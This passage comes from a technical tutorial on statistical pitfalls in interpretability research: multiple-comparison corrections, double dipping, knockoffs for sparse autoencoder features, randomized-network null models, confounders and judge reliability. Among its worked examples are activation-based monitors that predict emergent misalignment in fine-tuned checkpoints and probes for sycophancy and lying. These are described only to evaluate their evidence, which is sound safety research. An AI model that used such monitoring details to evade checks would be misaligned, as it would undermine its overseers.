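
The 224 correlations need a test that allows for both the search and the overlap between layers. A permutation test of the largest correlation does this by repeating the whole search on shuffled data. The team reassigns the trait scores to the datasets at random, keeping each dataset's seven scores together. It recalculates all 224 correlations and records only the largest absolute value. After a few thousand shuffles,

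$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffles with a largest value at least as high as the real one}}{1 + \text{number of shuffles}}$$

Shuffling breaks the link between projections and scores but doesn't change the projections, so similar layers stay similar. If the layers are nearly identical, the largest shuffled correlation will be only slightly higher than it would be for a single layer, so the test will be less strict than if the layers differed more.

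*Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) applied this test to a search over 1,089 locations in Mistral-7B. For each pair of demographic groups, such as Asian Hindus and Democrats aged 18 to 29, Robbani measured how differently the groups answered real opinion surveys and how far apart the model's activations at each location were for prompts describing them. The Spearman correlation between these two sets of distances measures how well a location reflects real differences of opinion. Most of the locations were the outputs of 1,024 attention heads, which move information between tokens.

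When the groups were shuffled, the 95th percentile of the highest correlation among the 1,024 heads was 0.34 to 0.46, depending on the type of group, so a correlation of 0.4 from the best head would not be convincing on its own. With the real groups, the highest correlation ranged from 0.45 to 0.74, and all six types of group passed the test, with p-values from below 0.0005 to 0.0155.

Searching more places also makes comparisons between models unfair. According to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, neural networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they grow. Researchers often test this by comparing every layer of one network with every layer of another and reporting the highest similarity. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers, while two 32-layer networks have 1,024. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show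 that deeper networks can score higher just because more pairs are searched. When they corrected for this with a permutation test of the maximum, and also for the effect of having more activations per layer, the growing similarity that earlier studies had found with global measures largely disappeared. The networks still matched in which items were each other's nearest neighbors.

### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg

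Three common corrections need only the p-values, while a permutation test of the largest correlation needs the original data. Suppose a team fixes the layer in advance, tests seven traits, and gets the p-values in the table. Five of them are below 0.05 before correction.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.0071 | 0.0071 | 0.0071 |
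| 2 | 0.008 | 0.0071 | 0.0083 | 0.0143 |
| 3 | 0.023 | 0.0071 | 0.0100 | 0.0214 |
| 4 | 0.026 | 0.0071 | 0.0125 | 0.0286 |
| 5 | 0.040 | 0.0071 | 0.0167 | 0.0357 |
| 6 | 0.210 | 0.0071 | 0.0250 | 0.0429 |
| 7 | 0.600 | 0.0071 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |
| **Findings kept** | | **1** | **2** | **4** |

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. With seven tests, the threshold for each is about 0.0071, or a 0.71 percent chance of a false positive. The chance of at least one false positive across all seven is then at most 5 percent, regardless of how the tests are related.

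Holm's method gives the same guarantee but keeps at least as many findings. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/7, the next with 0.05/6, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its limit. To see why this is safe, suppose three of the seven traits have no real relationship. By the time the method reaches the first of these, it can have accepted at most four others, so the limit is at most 0.05/3. The chance that any of the three p-values falls below 0.05/3 by luck is at most 5 percent.

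**Benjamini–Hochberg** controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among those reported. It sets a limit for each p-value by multiplying 0.05/7 by its rank, finds the largest p-value within its limit, and keeps that p-value and all smaller ones. The third p-value is above its limit but is kept because the fourth is within its own. *Why the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure tolerates correlated noise and when it does not* (2026) equivalently describes the procedure as using the highest cutoff at which the number of false positives expected from pure noise is at most 5 percent of the number of findings. Here the cutoff is 0.0286, at which seven noise tests would give 0.2 false positives on average, or 5 percent of the four findings.

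Bonferroni and Holm suit cases where a single false finding would do harm, such as when a developer will build a monitor on one trait. Benjamini–Hochberg suits lists of candidates for further study, where a few false entries are tolerable. Its 5 percent limit on the share of false entries is an average over many lists, so any one list may contain more. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) notes that the guarantee relies on independent tests, although it also holds for some kinds of positive correlation. Overlap between layers is also a problem, because if one trait has a real relationship that shows up at 30 layers, the procedure counts 30 findings and loosens the limit for the other six traits.

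The choice of correction method can change which correlations count as significant. *ProactBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well models go beyond what the user asked for, tested 36 correlations between benchmark scores across 16 models. Its Recovery score correlated significantly with three of six existing benchmarks. All three correlations remained significant after Benjamini–Hochberg correction, but none did after Holm correction.

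Bonferroni also works for confidence intervals. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) recommends dividing the allowed error among the components that researchers scan, and reporting the wider intervals alongside the uncorrected estimates. For a correlation of 0.90 over eight datasets, the ordinary 95 percent interval is 0.53 to 0.98. If that correlation is the strongest of 224 correlations, the corrected interval is −0.18 to 0.996.

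Researchers must also decide which tests to correct together. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) looks for components that sycophancy and lying share. It tested 18 combinations of six models and three types of intervention, and 14 remained significant after all 18 were corrected together. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026), which studies models of gene activity, tried correcting three different sets of tests. The main set had 95 tests, of which 63 remained significant. The other two were the full set of 153 tests and a set with one test for each of 27 analyses. Of 17 headline conclusions, 12 were the same for all three sets. Reporting this is more informative than defending a single choice of set.

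### Choosing and testing on the same data

Correlations that survive a correction for multiple tests are still too large. Suppose that 32 layers all have a true correlation of 0.5 with behavior, and a team measures each across 20 datasets. If the errors at different layers were independent, the best layer would show a correlation of about 0.78. In practice, neighboring layers have similar errors, so the exaggeration is smaller, but the correlation is still too high. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* calls this circular analysis, or "double dipping", because researchers use the same data to choose what to test and to test it.

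Neuroscientists argued publicly about this in 2009. In *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009) noted that many studies reported correlations above 0.8 between brain activity and personality measures, higher than such noisy measurements should allow. The papers rarely explained how the researchers had calculated the correlations, so Vul and colleagues asked them. Many had calculated a correlation for every voxel, kept the voxels that passed a threshold, and reported the average correlation among those.

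Nichols and Poline (2009), in *Commentary on Vul et al.*, called the argument overstated and objected that it cast suspicion on valid methods. They had a point, since a voxel that passes a properly corrected threshold is good evidence that some correlation exists, but its measured correlation is still too high on average. Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agreed that the published values were grossly inflated, but mainly blamed the combination of small samples and strict thresholds. The two explanations are compatible, since a strict threshold exaggerates estimates most when samples are small.

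### Splitting the data

The simplest fix is to choose the layer with one part of the data and calculate the correlation with another. Robbani chose the best head using three phrasings of the prompts and scored it on a fourth. Robbani also chose the best head using half of the demographic groups and scored it on the other half, repeating this 200 times.

| Groups defined by | Best of 1,024 heads | Same search, scored on held-out data |
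|---|---|---|
| age and party | 0.74 | 0.59 to 0.63 |
| education and income | 0.68 | 0.58 to 0.63 |
| religion and party | 0.60 | 0.50 to 0.52 |
| race and party | 0.61 | 0.41 to 0.52 |
| race and ideology | 0.50 | 0.30 to 0.41 |
| race and religion | 0.45 | 0.21 to 0.32 |

The weakest correlations shrink by the largest proportion, as one would expect if luck contributed more to them. Splitting the groups is a more demanding check than changing the phrasing, because a head that fits these particular groups by accident may do so under every phrasing.

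Robbani also followed a single head across all six types of group and found correlations from 0.33 to 0.67. This avoids selecting the best head separately for each type. However, Robbani had noticed this head because it kept appearing among the top ten, and acknowledges that this was a form of selection. The correlations remained significant after a Bonferroni correction for 1,024 heads.

With eight datasets, splitting them in half would leave four for choosing and four for testing, which is too few for either. Nested cross-validation uses the data more efficiently:

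1. Set one dataset aside.
2. Choose the layer, token position and everything else using only the other seven, and fit a line that predicts trait scores from projections.
3. Predict the score of the dataset set aside.
4. Repeat for each of the eight datasets, then compare the eight predictions with the actual scores.

The chosen layer may change from round to round, so the result describes the whole procedure rather than a particular layer. A common mistake is to choose the layer using all eight datasets and cross-validate only the fitted line, because the dataset set aside in each round has then already influenced the choice of layer.

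In the last step, it is better to measure how much smaller the prediction errors are than those from guessing the average of the other seven scores than to correlate the predictions with the actual scores. When the projection is useless, each prediction is roughly that average, which is lowest when the dataset set aside has the highest score, so the correlation is negative. The rounds also share most of their data, so a p-value that treats them as independent can be too low. In a two-part split of customer data, *Non-normal Limits and Joint Calibration of Cross-fitted Heterogeneity Tests* (2026) found a p-value of 0.035 when treating the two parts as independent, while three more cautious methods gave 0.09 to 0.17. Shuffling the scores and repeating the entire nested procedure avoids this problem.

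Selecting candidates on one dataset and testing them on another removes selection bias, but testing many candidates still requires a correction for multiple comparisons. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026), a study of medical language models, selected between 451 and 512 candidate groups of weights per model on one dataset and tested them on another. A candidate with no real effect has at most a 2.3 percent chance of passing the test. If none of the candidates has an effect, that still allows up to about 10 to 12 false findings per model on average.

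Some studies avoid selecting the best result. *One Mistake, Three Layers* (2026) uses a preregistered rule to find the first layer at which a signal passes a threshold and persists over the following layers. Another option is to report every result. Zeng and colleagues used the geometry of trait directions to help screen 32 traits. They report leave-one-out correlations of 0.58 to 0.61 depending on the range of layers, so the choice of layers hardly affects the result.

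### Implicit personalization: a grid of 80 correlations

In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) studied whether models tailor movie recommendations to hints about a user's race, gender or age. They wrote pairs of conversations that differed only in whether they contained such hints. For each pair, they measured how much the activations differed and how much the recommendations changed. Across 50 pairs, the correlation between the two was as high as 0.87.

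The reported correlation is the highest of 80. Five models, nine kinds of hint and two measures of change made 90 combinations, 80 of which gave a usable correlation. Yan and colleagues applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction within each model, but not across all five. An appendix lists multiple comparisons across all combinations and the reuse of samples among the concerns to be tested, but gives no result for either. It reports only how the two measures of change relate to each other.

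The published numbers allow a rough check of the grid. With 50 independent pairs and 80 tests, a correlation must reach about 0.47 to remain significant after a Bonferroni correction. The ten correlations for hints that the user is Black range from 0.49 to 0.85, so all of them pass. The 0.87 also passes, and its standard error is only about 0.03, so picking the highest value cannot have inflated it much. Some weak correlations that count as significant within one model, such as 0.29, fail.

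The reuse of samples is harder to judge. Yan and colleagues inserted activations from the conversation with hints into the neutral one, one layer at a time, and kept the ten layers where this shifted the next-token prediction most toward the one made with hints. They then calculated the correlations on the same conversations. This is less circular than choosing layers by their correlation, because a layer can have a large average effect without tracking differences between conversations. The bias is probably small, but choosing the layers with 25 pairs and calculating the correlation with the other 25 would measure it.

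Correcting in small groups matters more for another result from Yan and colleagues. They tested 405 ways in which one hint might alter the effect of another, correcting separately within 45 groups of tests, and 12 were significant after correction. If no hint altered the effect of any other, each group would still have up to a 5 percent chance of a false finding, so about two groups would contain one. The 12 came from seven groups, so some of these interactions are likely to be real, but the correction doesn't limit the share of false ones among them to 5 percent. Yan and colleagues also note that the interaction is not significant after correction when they pool the models.

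### Knockoffs for sparse autoencoder features

Sparse autoencoders greatly increase the number of tests. These are small networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few "features" out of many thousands. If someone tests 32,768 features against a behavior, about 1,600 will pass $p < 0.05$ by chance.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, tackled this with knockoffs, a way of controlling the false discovery rate without p-values. For each feature, the method generates a fake one that has the same correlations with the other features, without using the labels that the features are supposed to predict. A regression then uses the real and fake features together to predict the labels. If $\beta_j$ and $\tilde\beta_j$ are the weights of feature $j$ and its knockoff, the score is

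$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$$

A feature that adds no information is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it, so its score is equally likely to be negative or positive. The number of strongly negative scores therefore indicates how many strongly positive ones are due to chance. The method picks the smallest cutoff $t$ for which

$$\frac{1 + \text{number of scores} \le -t}{\text{number of scores} \ge t} \le q$$

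where $q$ is the target false discovery rate.

Enkhbayar applied this method to Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and 4,096 movie-review sentences labeled positive or negative. With $q = 0.1$, it selected 129 of 512 features. At most 11 features could have had equally strong negative scores, since $(1+11)/129$ is just under 0.1. If the method's assumptions hold, we should expect no more than about 13 of the 129 selections to be false.

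The paper also concludes that about 25 percent of highly active features carry information about sentiment and that the other 75 percent are "noise or spurious correlations". The second claim doesn't follow, because knockoffs limit how many features are falsely selected, but not how many are missed. A feature can also go unselected because another one carries the same information. The scores suggest that the method missed some informative features. There were 332 positive scores and at most 180 negative ones, an excess of about 150, which is more than the 129 features selected.

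Enkhbayar tested only the 512 most active of the autoencoder's 32,768 features, or 1.6 percent, so the results do not apply to the autoencoder as a whole. Enkhbayar acknowledges that this selection may leave out rare but important features.

Two other numbers in the paper are weaker evidence than they seem. The regression classified 77.4 percent of sentences correctly, but these were the sentences used to fit it, and the paper gives no accuracy for new ones. The average score of the selected features was 5.4 times the average absolute score of the others, which Enkhbayar presents as a signal-to-noise ratio. But the method selected those features because their scores were high, which raises the ratio even when there is no signal. Selecting the top quarter of 512 random draws from a bell curve gives a ratio of about 2.

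The guarantee also requires the knockoffs to match the real features' distribution. Enkhbayar drew them from a bell-shaped distribution, but some of the real features are zero for most sentences. The 10 percent figure is therefore approximate, and its accuracy is unknown. Testing the method on simulated labels, where we know which features matter, would show how accurate the figure is.

Even a perfectly controlled list would contain features that are associated with the labels but may not influence the model's output. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) tested this difference in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, using four pairs of models and autoencoders. They selected features on 7,063 prompts and evaluated them on 1,755 others. When switching off a single feature had an effect, predictions based on association got its direction right in only 17 to 35 percent of cases.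 Predictions based on the model's gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the activations, were right in 91 to 97 percent.

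## What should a correlation be compared with?

A significance test usually compares a correlation with zero, the value expected if two quantities are unrelated. But few quantities in language models are unrelated, because activations depend on the input text, fine-tuning changes many of them at once, and more capable models do better at most tasks. A correlation can therefore be far from zero, remain significant after every correction for multiple comparisons, and still reflect nothing the model learned about the trait being studied. A more useful comparison is with a null model, a case that resembles the real one but lacks the claimed relationship.

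### A random network that seems to recognize sentiment

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies standard methods to a network that has learned nothing. The researchers replaced all the parameters of BERT, an early language model, with random numbers. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews, each labeled positive or negative, through the network and averaged the activations over each sentence. They then correlated the main axes of variation at every layer with the labels. Some correlations had p-values below 0.05, and a probe trained on the activations predicted the labels better than chance.

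The paper calls such results "dead salmons", after the 2009 brain scan of a dead salmon. Correcting for the number of tests should remove the weak correlations, but the probe's result is harder to dismiss. Even a random network gives each word its own consistent pattern of activations, so a probe can use the information in the words to learn which patterns go with positive reviews, without any contribution from BERT's training.

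The remedy is to run the whole analysis on many randomized networks. The p-value comes from the same formula as in a permutation test, with randomized networks in place of shuffles. The test is valid for any number of randomized networks $B$, but the p-value cannot fall below $1/(B+1)$, which is 0.048 for 20 networks and 0.0099 for 100. A result of $p = 0.0099$ from 100 networks therefore means only that none of them produced a correlation as strong as the real network's. Testing 12 layers with a Bonferroni correction requires at least 239 randomized networks before any layer can reach significance at the 0.05 level.

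With 100 randomized networks for each of three tasks, the paper found:

- **Sentiment.** Probes on every layer of the trained BERT clearly beat guessing, but on no layer did they significantly beat the randomized networks.
- **Parts of speech.** When the task was to tell nouns from verbs and so on, only the middle layers beat the randomized networks.
- **Location.** Probes on a small model called Pythia-160m predicted the coordinates of places from their names. The word embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer, already accounted for about 45 percent of the variance. After passing through randomized layers, they still accounted for about 38 percent. The trained model's last layers did better by about 25 standard deviations of the randomized results, but the gain was modest in size.

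The sentiment result shows that above-chance probe accuracy is not evidence of learning. It doesn't rule out that BERT learned something about sentiment, because BERT's advantage over randomized networks grew in later layers and a probe on averaged activations is a crude measure.

### Four kinds of failure, and a framework

The paper sorts the ways in which an explanation of a network can fail into four groups:

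- **Estimation error:** the result would change with another seed or dataset, or the researchers ignored multiple comparisons.
- **Misspecification:** even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly, like a straight line through a curve.
- **Non-identifiability:** several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- **A mismatch between measurement and claim:** for example, researchers can read a concept from the activations and conclude that the network computes it.

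Ordinary statistics deals with estimation error, and null models deal with much of the mismatch. According to the paper, the deeper problem is non-identifiability, which it illustrates with a tiny network. The network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. Switching off either node leaves the output unchanged, so the other node alone seems to explain it. But forcing A to 1 while the input is 0 changes the output to 1, which rules out the explanation that only B matters. Forcing B to 1 rules out "only A matters" in the same way.

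In the proposed framework, an explanation is a simpler model that answers questions about the network. Researchers should state which questions it must answer and how much each counts ($\mu$), what kinds of explanation they allow ($\mathcal{E}$), and how they measure error ($D$). The best explanation $e$ in $\mathcal{E}$ has the lowest average error

$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\left[D(\text{network's answer to } q,\ \text{explanation's answer to } q)\right]$$

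For projections, the question might be what trait score each fine-tuned copy of a model will get. Each allowed explanation is a straight line that predicts the score from one projection, and the error is the squared difference between the predicted and actual scores. If the "evil" and "impolite" projections rise together in every dataset, both predict the score equally well, and more data of the same kind will not show which one matters.

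The paper also answers five other positions. Some researchers expect better methods to solve the problem, but many of the proposed fixes, such as random baselines, are also statistical. Realists believe that a network implements one true algorithm, but they still need evidence that singles it out. Others would pick the simplest explanation, which doesn't help when two are equally simple, as with A and B. A fourth group prefers descriptive statistics without causal claims, which can describe a network but can't show that a component *does* something. Pragmatists judge an explanation by its usefulness, but the paper replies that a benchmark of usefulness needs a null model too. The paper exempts exploratory work, studies of what users understand, and systems without a fixed distribution of inputs.

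### What each null model rules out

| Null model | What it keeps | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Activations and the whole search | Coincidence and overfitting |
| All weights randomized | Architecture and input text | Differences in wording that any network would pass on |
| Layers randomized, embeddings kept | Trained word embeddings | Information already present in single words |
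| Random directions | Activations and trait scores | General movement that almost any direction picks up |
| Directions for unrelated concepts | The recipe for finding directions | An effect that any meaningful direction would have |
| Fine-tuning on neutral data | Amount and format of training | Side effects of fine-tuning in general |

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on several versions of the same models, including some with randomized weights. They had a language model describe the resulting features, then scored how well the descriptions identified the words that activate each feature. In the larger models, trained and randomized versions got similar scores. When the researchers fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each word, the scores fell to near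 chance. High scores therefore seem to require consistent word vectors, but not training. A more specific measure did separate the versions. In later layers of trained models, features respond to a wider variety of tokens, while in randomized models they stay tied to one or a few.

**Random directions** are most important as a comparison for projections, because fine-tuning often moves activations along one dominant axis. Suppose that 80 percent of the variation between fine-tuned copies lies along one axis, with the rest spread over many others, and that trait scores rise in step with movement along that axis. Half of all random directions will then have a correlation of at least 0.80 with the trait scores, ignoring the sign. Each direction picks up only a tiny part of the movement, but that doesn't lower the correlation, because correlations don't depend on scale. In the four models that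 Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned, one axis accounted for 37 to 78 percent of this variation. They also tested random directions, which did much worse than their trait directions.

Steering results should also be compared with results from random directions. *Many Are My Names* (2026) steered a model with 50 random directions at each of three layers, and 72, 60 and 40 percent of the directions at those layers passed the filter for having an effect, so passing the filter is weak evidence that a direction means anything. But none of the random directions produced the effects that the study linked to the model's Assistant persona, so those effects are much better evidence.

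**Rotated activations.** Applying the same random rotation $Q$ to all activations preserves the distances between them. If the trait direction $d$ stays fixed, the new projection is $(Qh) \cdot d = h \cdot (Q^{\top}d)$, which is the original activation projected onto a random direction. If the researcher recalculates the direction after rotating, the projection is $(Qh) \cdot (Qd) = h \cdot d$, the same as before. Rotation can therefore test claims about a fixed direction or single neurons, but not claims about a direction or linear probe refitted to the rotated activations.

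A direction can be compared with directions for unrelated concepts, which is a stricter test than comparing it with random directions, since those usually don't represent anything in the model. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) used this stricter test on a defense that adds the "evil" direction to a model's activations while fine-tuning it on harmful data. Directions for other traits, rescaled to the same length, gave little protection against becoming evil, so the defense depends on the direction's content as well as its size.

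### Cheap rival predictors

A developer who only wants a warning may not care where its information comes from, but will care whether a predictor that is easier to compute works as well. Nghiem and colleagues compared their monitor with several such predictors on the same 468 checkpoints. The AUROC in the table is the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen dangerous checkpoint above a randomly chosen safe one, so guessing gives 0.5.

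| Predictor | AUROC | Dangerous checkpoints missed (of 217) | False alarms (of 251) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | 0.763 | 102 | 40 |
| Size of the weight change | 0.760 | 109 | 42 |
| Size of the weight change, layer by layer | 0.937 | 37 | 27 |
| Distance the average activation moved | 0.959 | 52 | 5 |
| Projections on seven trait directions | 0.989 | 4 | 5 |

The trait directions score 0.489 higher than guessing but only 0.030 higher than plain activation movement. The monitor could therefore rank checkpoints almost as well using plain movement alone. The small difference still matters in practice, because at the same number of false alarms, the monitor misses 4 dangerous checkpoints with trait directions and 52 with plain movement.

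A probe should also be compared with a simple classifier that uses only the text. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared probes for sycophancy with a classifier that uses only which words a response contains. On Gemma-3-12B, the word classifier reached an AUROC of 0.97 for factual questions and 0.91 for opinions, only 0.01 to 0.03 below the probes. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 0.03 to 0.08, so most of what the probes detected in both models was visible in the wording. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), by contrast, a word classifier trained on synthetic conversations did much worse than a probe on the evaluation datasets.

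*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if it beats both always guessing the most common answer and a classifier that reads the prompt. *Represented but misread* (2026), which studies whether models represent who wrote a text, compares its probes with four baselines on the same held-out groups of texts: short character sequences, words and word pairs, 14 surface statistics such as text length, and the average word embedding.

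The rule is a good minimum, but a probe can pass it by beating a weak baseline. A model computes its activations from the text, so a good enough reader could in principle find the same information in the text. Beating word counts shows that the information is easier to read from the activations than from word counts.

Predictions made before training should be compared with ratings made by reading the training data. The language model in *Alignment Forecasting* reached a correlation of 0.79 by rating datasets, without access to activations. A projection computed from training data should predict better than such ratings on the same datasets. It should also predict better than average response length, since a direction found by contrasting long flattering answers with short blunt ones may partly measure length.

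### General ability and general drift

A confounder is something that affects both quantities and so makes them correlate. The most common confounder in comparisons between models is general ability. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found that correlations between eight benchmarks averaged 0.82 and ranged from 0.42 to 0.96. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor accounted for 75 percent of the variance in ten benchmarks across 156 models. Any internal measurement that improves as models get better will therefore correlate with almost any benchmark.

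When researchers fine-tune copies of one model, the usual confounder is general drift, the change that occurs whatever the training data contain. Hunter and colleagues measured it by fine-tuning three models on data written to bring out no particular trait. In Qwen3.5-9B, this shifted traits about half as much as training on a different trait typically did. The model's average drift across traits also correlated at 0.88 with the difference between it and its base version, the model before post-training. Almost any fine-tuning seems to undo part of the post-training. General drift alone therefore predicts many side effects fairly well, and a trait direction should predict them better than general drift does.

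### A partial correlation worked by hand

A partial correlation measures how closely two quantities move together once a third has been accounted for. The researcher fits a straight line that predicts $x$ from $z$, fits another that predicts $y$ from $z$, and correlates what the lines leave over. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) does this with tests on unfamiliar data, removing performance on familiar data first, because better models tend to do well on both. The same result follows from the three ordinary correlations:

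$$r_{xy \cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{xz}^2)(1 - r_{yz}^2)}}$$

*Benchmarking Multilingual Document Understanding in Vision-Language Models* (Gabburo, Baiamonte and colleagues, 2026) tested 45 models on 13 document-page tasks, such as copying text, finding names and translating. The average correlation between two tasks was 0.66. Controlling for general ability, measured as a model's average score on the remaining tasks, reduced it to 0.09.

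Their published scores are enough to work out one pair. Let $x$ be the score for copying text, $y$ the score for finding names and other entities, and $z$ the average of the other 11 tasks. Across the 45 models, $r_{xy} = 0.561$, $r_{xz} = 0.740$ and $r_{yz} = 0.925$, so

$$r_{xy \cdot z} = \frac{0.561 - 0.740 \times 0.925}{\sqrt{(1 - 0.740^2)(1 - 0.925^2)}} = \frac{-0.1235}{0.2556} = -0.48$$

Models that copy text well also tend to find entities well, but among models of equal general ability, better copiers tend to be worse at finding entities. Gabburo and colleagues describe such a trade-off between transcription and extracting meaning. The negative correlation depends heavily on three models built specifically for reading text from images. One of them, dots.ocr, scores 75.6 for copying text and 0.3 for finding entities, because it answers every request in the same fixed format. Without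 these three, the partial correlation is −0.19, with a Fisher interval from −0.47 to 0.12 even if the other 42 models are treated as independent. The data show that specialized models perform unevenly across the two tasks, but provide only weak evidence of a trade-off among general-purpose models.

### How the adjustment can mislead

**The control may be a poor measure of the confounder.** Researchers often use a model's size as a stand-in for general ability. In the document benchmark, size accounts for only 41 percent of the variance in the average score. If the tasks correlate at 0.66 purely because of general ability, controlling for size would still leave a correlation of about 0.53, which researchers could easily mistake for a specific link between tasks.

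Even an average over many tasks is an imperfect control. If all 13 tasks correlated at 0.66 and shared nothing but general ability, controlling for the average of the other 11 would leave a correlation of $0.66/(1 + 11 \times 0.66) = 0.08$. A single general ability would therefore produce almost exactly the observed average of 0.09. However, pairs of similar tasks kept an average correlation of 0.38, against 0.07 for other pairs. Gabburo and colleagues report a p-value of 0.009 for this difference, but it may be too small because they shuffled the 78 pairs as if they were separate observations, although all of them come from the same 13 tasks.

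**The control variable may include the scores being studied.** If the average had included all 13 tasks, the same calculation would have left a correlation of −0.08, because a score above the overall average must be offset by scores below it. This effect is small with many tasks, but with three equally variable and equally correlated traits, controlling for their average forces every partial correlation to −0.50, regardless of how the models behave. A study that controls for "general misalignment" by averaging a few trait scores could therefore find trade-offs that don't exist.

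**The relationship may be curved.** Suppose five copies of a model train on 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, 4,000 and 5,000 examples. Their projections are 2, 6, 8, 9 and 10, and their trait scores are 10, 50, 70, 80 and 80. Both may depend only on the amount of training. But both rise quickly and then level off, so subtracting a straight-line fit to the amount of training leaves a similar curve in each, and the partial correlation is 0.98.

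Adjusting for a variable can also remove part of the effect under study. For example, movement along a trait direction is part of the total movement of the activations, so controlling for the total removes some of the trait movement too. With few models, a real relationship may also lose significance after adjustment. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) controlled for model size, model family and scores on other benchmarks, and then found that no commonsense benchmark correlated significantly with performance on other tasks. For some tasks, though, commonsense scores still improved predictions for model families left out of the fitting. The study had too few models for the lack of significant correlations to show that there was no relationship.

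Researchers who can run the training themselves can avoid most of these problems with a matched experiment. Nghiem and colleagues took dangerous answers to questions about extreme sports and had a language model write a harmless answer to each question. They then fine-tuned four models separately on each set, with the same settings. Models trained on the dangerous answers gave misaligned responses in 7.4 to 26.4 percent of cases, compared with at most 0.46 percent for those trained on the harmless ones. In the Llama model, harmless training moved the seven projections 72 percent as far as dangerous training did, but the monitor's predicted rate of misalignment was only 21 percent as high. In the Qwen model, the figures were 65 and 39 percent. The monitor therefore responds to more than general drift, and this conclusion doesn't depend on assuming linearity or on how accurately the drift was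 measured.

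## How does random error in a judge's scores change a correlation?

The calculations so far have mostly treated trait scores as exact. But the scores usually come from an LLM judge, which can rate the same response 60 on one call and 75 on the next. Random errors like these weaken a correlation on average, by an amount that depends on how large the errors are compared with the real differences between the cases.

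### Reliability and attenuation

Treat each measurement as a true value plus a random error, $X = T + E$, where the true value is the average over endless repetitions. If the errors are unrelated to the true values, the two variances add up. Reliability is the share of the total that comes from real differences:

$$R = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_E^2}$$

Now take two such measurements, a projection $X$ and a trait score $Y$, whose errors are also unrelated to each other. The errors then add nothing to the covariance, on average, so $X$ and $Y$ have the same covariance as their true values. But the errors do increase the spread. The standard deviation of $X$ is the true one divided by $\sqrt{R_X}$, and likewise for $Y$. A correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, so

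$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{R_X R_Y}$$

Random error weakens the expected correlation, an effect called attenuation. If the true correlation is 0.80 and the reliabilities are 0.9 for the projection and 0.6 for the trait score, the expected correlation is $0.80 \times \sqrt{0.54} = 0.59$. A straight line would then account for 35 percent of the variance instead of 64 percent. The projection's reliability is below 1 even if the model's activations are the same every time it reads a given prompt, because other prompts would have given a somewhat different average.

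Reliability also depends on which cases the researchers compare. If a judge's errors have a standard deviation of 10 points and the datasets' true scores have a standard deviation of 20, the reliability is $400/500 = 0.80$. For a more uniform group of datasets, whose true scores have a standard deviation of 5, the same judge's reliability is 0.20. Researchers therefore can't assume that a reliability figure from one study holds in another.

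### Noisy studies can still exaggerate

When studies are small and only significant results get published, this selection can inflate a correlation by more than noise in the scores weakens it. A high correlation from noisy scores is then not especially convincing, because the true correlation may be lower. For example, with a true correlation of 0.50 and the same reliabilities, the expected correlation is 0.37, but the significant positive correlations from studies with eight datasets will average about 0.8.

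### Averaging over responses

Averaging $k$ scores with independent errors leaves the true variance unchanged and divides the error variance by $k$. Putting this into the definition of reliability gives the Spearman–Brown formula:

$$R_k = \frac{kR_1}{1 + (k-1)R_1}$$

Suppose one response has a reliability of 0.3 as a measure of how sycophantic a fine-tuned model is overall. The mean of 20 responses then has a reliability of $6/6.7$, or about 0.90. The table continues the earlier example, in which the true correlation is 0.80 and the projection has a reliability of 0.9.

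| Responses averaged per dataset | Reliability of the trait score | Expected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.75 |

Random error in a judge's scores is one reason correlations across datasets tend to be higher than correlations across single responses. A correlation of 0.72 across datasets in one study is therefore not evidence of a stronger relationship than a correlation of 0.42 across responses in another. The two studies may be measuring different relationships, because their units of analysis differ.

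The formula requires independent errors, which is doubtful when researchers average over several judges. *RoPoLL* (2026), a study of panels of LLM judges, found average correlations between judges of 0.49 on two benchmarks and 0.71 on a third. It treats these correlations as overlap between the judges, which would make even an unlimited number of judges worth only about 2.0 or 1.4 independent ones. But judges also agree when they are right, and if their errors were independent, 0.49 would be the reliability of one judge and the average of 13 judges would have a reliability of 0.93. The correlations alone don't show which interpretation is correct.

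### How consistent are judges when they score the same thing again?

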